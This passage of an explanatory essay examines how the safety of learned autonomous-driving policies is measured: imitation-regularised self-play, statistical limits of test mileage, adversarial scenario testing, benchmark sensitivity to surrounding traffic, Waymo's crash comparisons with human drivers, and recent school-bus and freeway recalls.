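Another way to change a policy's style is to show it how people drive. Cornelisse and colleagues published a test of this in June 2026. They first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, made up of 200 scenes of nine seconds. They then trained a new policy by self-play and penalised it for departing from the imitation model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

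Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual training objective, $\tau$ is the imitation model, $\pi$ is the policy and $o$ is what the car observes. The last term is large when the policy assigns low probability to an action that is likely under the imitation model. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.075.

The imitation model succeeded in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic, but the policy trained with its help succeeded in 97%. At-fault collisions fell by two-thirds compared with self-play alone. The share of these collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. The policies kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and stopped cutting in.

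But the human data did not reduce the total number of failures, and the overall success rate was 97% with or without it. The car had fewer collisions but left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes rather than 0.6%. The change is an improvement if the car only hits a kerb, but not if it drives onto a pavement with people on it. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because 1.2% of the human drives also counted as leaving the road when the researchers replayed them in their simulator with the policy's coarse set of actions.

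The researchers say that ordinary self-play policies rush because of discounting, and that human data partly corrects this. People want to arrive on time but rarely try to arrive as early as possible. A discount factor closer to 1 might achieve some of this effect without human data, but it would not teach a car which gaps other drivers expect it to leave.

*SPACeR* (2025) also uses a model of human driving to guide self-play, on the grounds that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that an earlier method of this type, HR-PPO, keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. This is a real drawback if the aim is to drive better than people do. But being predictable is part of driving well on a road full of human drivers, and half an hour of data constrains the policy fairly loosely.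 A more practical worry is that the policy could learn bad habits, such as speeding, from the recorded drivers.

### Who should choose the setting?

Car makers already sell adjustable driving styles. Tesla's driver-assistance software has offered profiles that range from relaxed to assertive, and later versions added speed profiles. In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States because a version of the software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). Drivers could enable this by choosing a profile that allowed it, and the car was supposed to do it only when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

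One argument for allowing such a setting is that most missed stops in the Tartu audit were at junctions where the car had nobody to give way to. But that condition depends on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a stop sign gives a driver time to notice someone they missed at first. The person who chooses the profile also gets all the time saved, while people outside the car bear part of the risk. The Tartu collision figures also suggest that others share the risk, since careful drivers could do little about reckless ones.

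Passengers could reasonably choose the settings that mainly affect themselves, such as how gently the car accelerates, while the manufacturer fixes the weights on collisions and traffic rules within limits set by a regulator. The Gigaflow analysis suggests that passengers would still have plenty of choice, because comfort and lane position accounted for much of the visible variation. But the two groups of settings aren't fully separate, since a car with a low comfort weight takes corners more aggressively, which also affects a cyclist beside it.

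The operator of a robotaxi would normally choose its driving style. Faster trips bring in more fares, but a single serious crash can stop the service. An overly cautious robotaxi also holds up the traffic behind it, so the most cautious setting is not necessarily the best one for other road users.

A safety record applies only to the settings that produced it. The 17.5 years between incidents in Gigaflow came from one cautious configuration. The policy accepts 12 reward settings, and with only three levels for each there would be 531,441 combinations. A manufacturer could realistically test a few fixed profiles, but it could not vouch for every combination if users could adjust each setting freely.

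## From simulated scores to safety on the road

Even a policy with fixed settings needs a very long record before the absence of crashes means much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this in the paper that introduced RSS. Suppose a car has an accident with probability $p$ in each hour of driving, independently of every other hour, and a tester drives it for $1/p$ hours. The chance that the tester sees no accident is

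$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge \left(e^{-2p}\right)^{1/p} = e^{-2} \approx 0.14$$

The inequality holds because $1-p$ is at least $e^{-2p}$ whenever $p$ is below 0.1. When accidents are rare, the actual chance of seeing none is about 37%, so a test of this length will often fail to distinguish the car from one that never has accidents.

The three researchers estimate a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. They think society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles to test. Both distances are minimums, because a tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$ needs about $3/p$ hours without an accident, since $(1-p)^{3/p}$ is about 5%. That comes to 90 million miles for the human rate and 90 billion for the safer one. The miles also have to be representative,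 because almost any car can cover a long distance safely on empty roads.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing a single line of the planning software restarts the count of test miles. This seems too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged and the old miles remain some evidence, but nobody can be sure in advance which updates those are.

Simulation can easily supply the distance. At the speed reported for PufferDrive, a thousand graphics processors could simulate a billion hours of driving in about a day and a half. It is harder to know whether the simulator is right. Suppose it predicts one policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. The developer then trains a new policy that, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If simulated drivers never get confused, the simulator won't predict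 these accidents, even though it was right about the old policy. Reinforcement learning probably makes the problem worse, because training reinforces whatever works on the simulated drivers, whether or not it would work on people.

### Testing the dangerous moments

Most test miles are uneventful, and a tester can save a great deal of driving by skipping them. Feng, Sun and colleagues published an influential way to do this in 2023, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding vehicles, not the car under test, when to make a dangerous manoeuvre such as a sudden cut-in. They removed the moments when no crash was possible from the training data and joined up the rest.

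A crash rate measured in such traffic is far too high, so the method weights each crash by how likely the other drivers' behaviour would be in real traffic:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is what the other vehicles did in test $i$, $P$ is its probability on real roads, and $Q$ is its probability in the test. This is the correction described earlier for oversampling dangerous scenes in training. If the test makes dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times as common as they are on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

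Feng and colleagues tried the method on a real car driving among simulated vehicles on test tracks, and found that it sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At those rates, 30 billion miles of testing would fall to between 300,000 and 30 million. The method's weak point is its weights, which depend on the recordings. If the recordings make dangerous cut-ins look ten times rarer than they are, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about ten times too low. A hazard missing from the traffic model adds nothing to the estimate, however long the test runs.

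Later work has often kept the focus on difficult moments but dropped the weighting. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the company's account of how it trains self-driving lorries, describes giving simulated drivers conflicting goals, such as by having 60% of them attempt a lane change at once. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses the 1,000 Waymo recordings with the most interaction, judged by signs such as crossing paths, sharp braking near other vehicles and low times to collision. Tests like these are good for finding faults and ranking planners, but their collision rates can't be converted into crashes per mile.

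### The same policy in different traffic

That benchmark, BehaviorBench, published in May 2026, gives the clearest recent evidence on how much a safety score depends on the other drivers. The researchers trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward that depended only on whether the car collided, left the road or reached its goal. They then tested it among four kinds of traffic, on the 1,000 interactive scenes and 1,000 random ones. The last column gives a standard measure of how closely each kind of traffic resembles human driving in the interactive scenes.

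| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions, random scenes | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.64 |
| Rule-driven (Intelligent Driver Model) | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.67 |
| Driven by SMART, a model trained to imitate people | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.74 |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 9.5% | 0.80 |

The policy looks safest in the traffic that least resembles human driving. In interactive scenes, it causes about nine times as many collisions among cars that imitate people as among cars running the same policy. Even in the random scenes, which last about nine seconds, an at-fault collision rate of 1.7% means at least one such collision about every nine minutes.

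More training of the same kind did not steadily improve the collision rate among rule-driven cars, which stayed about ten times as high as in self-play over 100 billion steps. The researchers also trained a policy with a more complex reward, which added terms for comfort and lane position and raised the fixed part of the crash penalty from 0.5 to 3. This policy also had few collisions in self-play, but the gap was larger, judging by the researchers' plot of collision rates during training. A higher penalty trains a policy to avoid the crashes that occur in training, and this policy rarely encountered cars that drove differently from its own.

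Cautious traffic was harder for the planners than aggressive traffic. The self-play policy caused collisions in 5.1% of interactive scenes with cautious drivers and 3.6% with aggressive ones, and the other four planners showed the same pattern. The most likely reason is that cautious cars hesitate or stop where the planners act as if they will have moved on.

Results improved when a rule-based planner drove and handed over to the learned policy only when every rule-based plan failed. Among rule-driven cars, this combination caused collisions in 0.8% of interactive scenes and reached the goal in 77%, compared with 1.7% and 25% for the rule-based planner alone. Varying the reward weights in training, as Gigaflow did, also seems to help, although its policy went 17.5 years between incidents only when the other cars were copies of it driving carefully.

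### What log replay distorts

The 21.2% in log replay is almost certainly too high, since replayed drivers never brake for the policy. Under the benchmark's fault rule, a car is not at fault if it is standing still when hit, but a moving car is at fault if it closes in on a vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle's driver would have moved aside in reality.

Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. The recorded drivers were reacting to the human whose place the policy has taken. If the policy follows roughly the same path, they slow down and make room at the right moments, so the policy scores well without having to negotiate those gaps. Replayed drivers also can't be confused by strange behaviour, so replay can't reveal the kind of accident in the simulator example above.

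Reactive tests often include some replay. In BehaviorBench, pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, whatever the cars around them do, and any contact with them counts as the planner's fault. Of the four results, I would trust the one with human-like traffic most, but SMART is far from a perfect human driver. When used as a planner, it left the road in about 3–7% of interactive scenes, depending on the other traffic.

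### Counting safety events on real roads

Testing on real roads removes the doubt about realism, but testers still have to choose what to count. Companies that test with a safety driver have long counted disengagements, when the driver takes over from the system. Disengagements are much more frequent than crashes, so data accumulates quickly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep its count low by testing on easy roads, and that near-accidents may not predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases. The measure also doesn't apply to a driverless service, which has no safety driver to take over.

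Crash counts depend on the reporting rules. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that, until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. By contrast, about half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those causing injury, are never reported to the police.

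Even two rates based on police reports can differ by almost half, depending on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, notes on its safety dashboard that a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the national rates were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The commonly quoted figure of one crash per 800,000 km is close to the first rate. The second, equivalent to one crashed vehicle per 490,000 km, is the right comparison for an individual driver or a single policy.

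There is no comparable national count of near misses or traffic violations. They become known when someone happens to record them, so it is hard to calculate a rate for either robotaxis or human drivers.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo has the longest driverless record, with 271.3 million miles covered without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its crash rates, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates from that study.

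| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | Minor contact |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | How bad the injury was |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Most injuries to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Everything less severe |

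These differences are large and fairly robust. The 95% reduction is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. But even allowing for chance in a count that small, Waymo's true crash rate is very likely at least 85% lower than that of human drivers.

The injury figure depends on two assumptions that favour Waymo. First, the company raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Second, the figure counts miles driven with nobody in the car to be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger, and AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* (2026) reports that the Waymo was empty in 31 of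 the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study. In the extreme case where half of all Waymo miles were empty and could never lead to an injury, the rate for the other half would be 1.34, which is still almost 50% below the unadjusted human rate.

The IIHS study matters most because Waymo did not run it. IIHS researchers started with 736 crashes reported by several companies and judged that 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. That standard involves judgement, but the sorting would have to be badly wrong to hide a threefold difference. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The gap doesn't show that either study is wrong, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo weights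 the human rate towards the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage, and its staff have described the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. But Waymo chooses what to display, and in June 2025 it narrowed its dashboard to the most severe outcomes, although the rates for minor crashes can still be downloaded (Waymo release notes, 2025). Other companies publish no driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate a crash rate. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

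Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. These make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, but the dashboard doesn't show how often the Waymo was the car in front. Head-on crashes were the danger in the overtaking example. Waymo had nine that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant.

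A record pooled over six years also covers many versions of the software. It is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the latest version.

### Recalls without a crash

Several of the most serious regulatory actions against Waymo concern behaviour that caused no reported collision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo updated its software on 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

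NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs another such incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus.

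Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the company's chief safety officer says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That could well be true, given how the other drivers behaved that morning. But on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents came after the recall's software update (summarised in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

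Later that month, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three robotaxis had separately driven into closed construction zones and that another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls*. Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Reports give the number of vehicles as 3,871 or, in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a remedy.

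This behaviour would not affect the rates in the table above, and most simulated benchmarks would miss it too. A cost function based on contact returns zero when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

### Should safety mean more than a low crash rate?

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that cases like these call for a new definition of safety. The main industry standard for vehicle electronics defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of injury to people. Companies often make the simpler claim that their cars cause less harm on average than human drivers.

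Both definitions leave out problems that robotaxis have already caused. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Some cars stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which lowered their own crash risk but could delay an ambulance. In other cases, groups of cars lost their connection and stopped at once, and a single car drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. In addition to a low average, Koopman and Widen want definitions to cover a car's duty to stay within the conditions it can handle, its effects on other road users, and its compliance with legal and ethical limits.

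The opposing view is that safety should be judged by average harm. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, comes close to this view in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026). Its chief executive complains there that people have expected autonomous vehicles "to be flawless" while accepting the deaths caused by human drivers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes. On this view, preventing those crashes matters more than the fact that the same fleet sometimes blocks a fire engine.

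Some of this disagreement is about measurement. A complete average of harm would include a death caused by a delayed ambulance. Koopman and Widen's worry that robotaxis will draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, is also about average harm. Their point about who bears the risk is different. Eleven of the 74 incidents took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. It is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, so the cars may not have behaved unusually there, but a citywide average would hide the concentration whatever its cause.

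I think the average should decide whether robotaxis are allowed on the road, but not whether a particular fault gets fixed. When cars are recalled for failing to stop for school buses, the relevant comparison is with the same cars after the fix, which need not make them worse at anything else. There is also a reason to fix faults before anyone gets hurt, which is that thousands of cars run the same software and share its faults. A good average from the past does not limit the damage a new fault could do.

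The two views conflict more directly when a regulator takes autonomous cars off the road. If people then make the same trips in human-driven cars, a ban could increase injuries. The published comparison can't show whether California's freeway ban has this effect, because Waymo's human benchmarks cover only surface streets.

### Reinforcement learning in deployed vehicles

The crash rates in these road records reflect the whole service, including its sensors, its choice of roads and its remote assistants. They do not show how safe reinforcement learning is, because companies disclose little about how they train the software in their cars. Waymo researchers have published work on reinforcement learning, but that work does not establish what the company's robotaxis use or how much reinforcement learning contributes.

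PlusAI is more open about its method. It trains simulated drivers by self-play, then uses the traffic they produce to generate difficult merges, cut-ins and near misses for its lorry software, SuperDrive. The software also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. On the road, the learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer screens them for collisions before the lorry follows one.

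This design is similar to the shields described earlier, and it suggests that the company does not rely on learned behaviour alone. PlusAI describes the safety of SuperDrive's driving as "now moving beyond human capability", but it supports this only with a description of the training, much of which takes place in simulation, and gives no crash rate.
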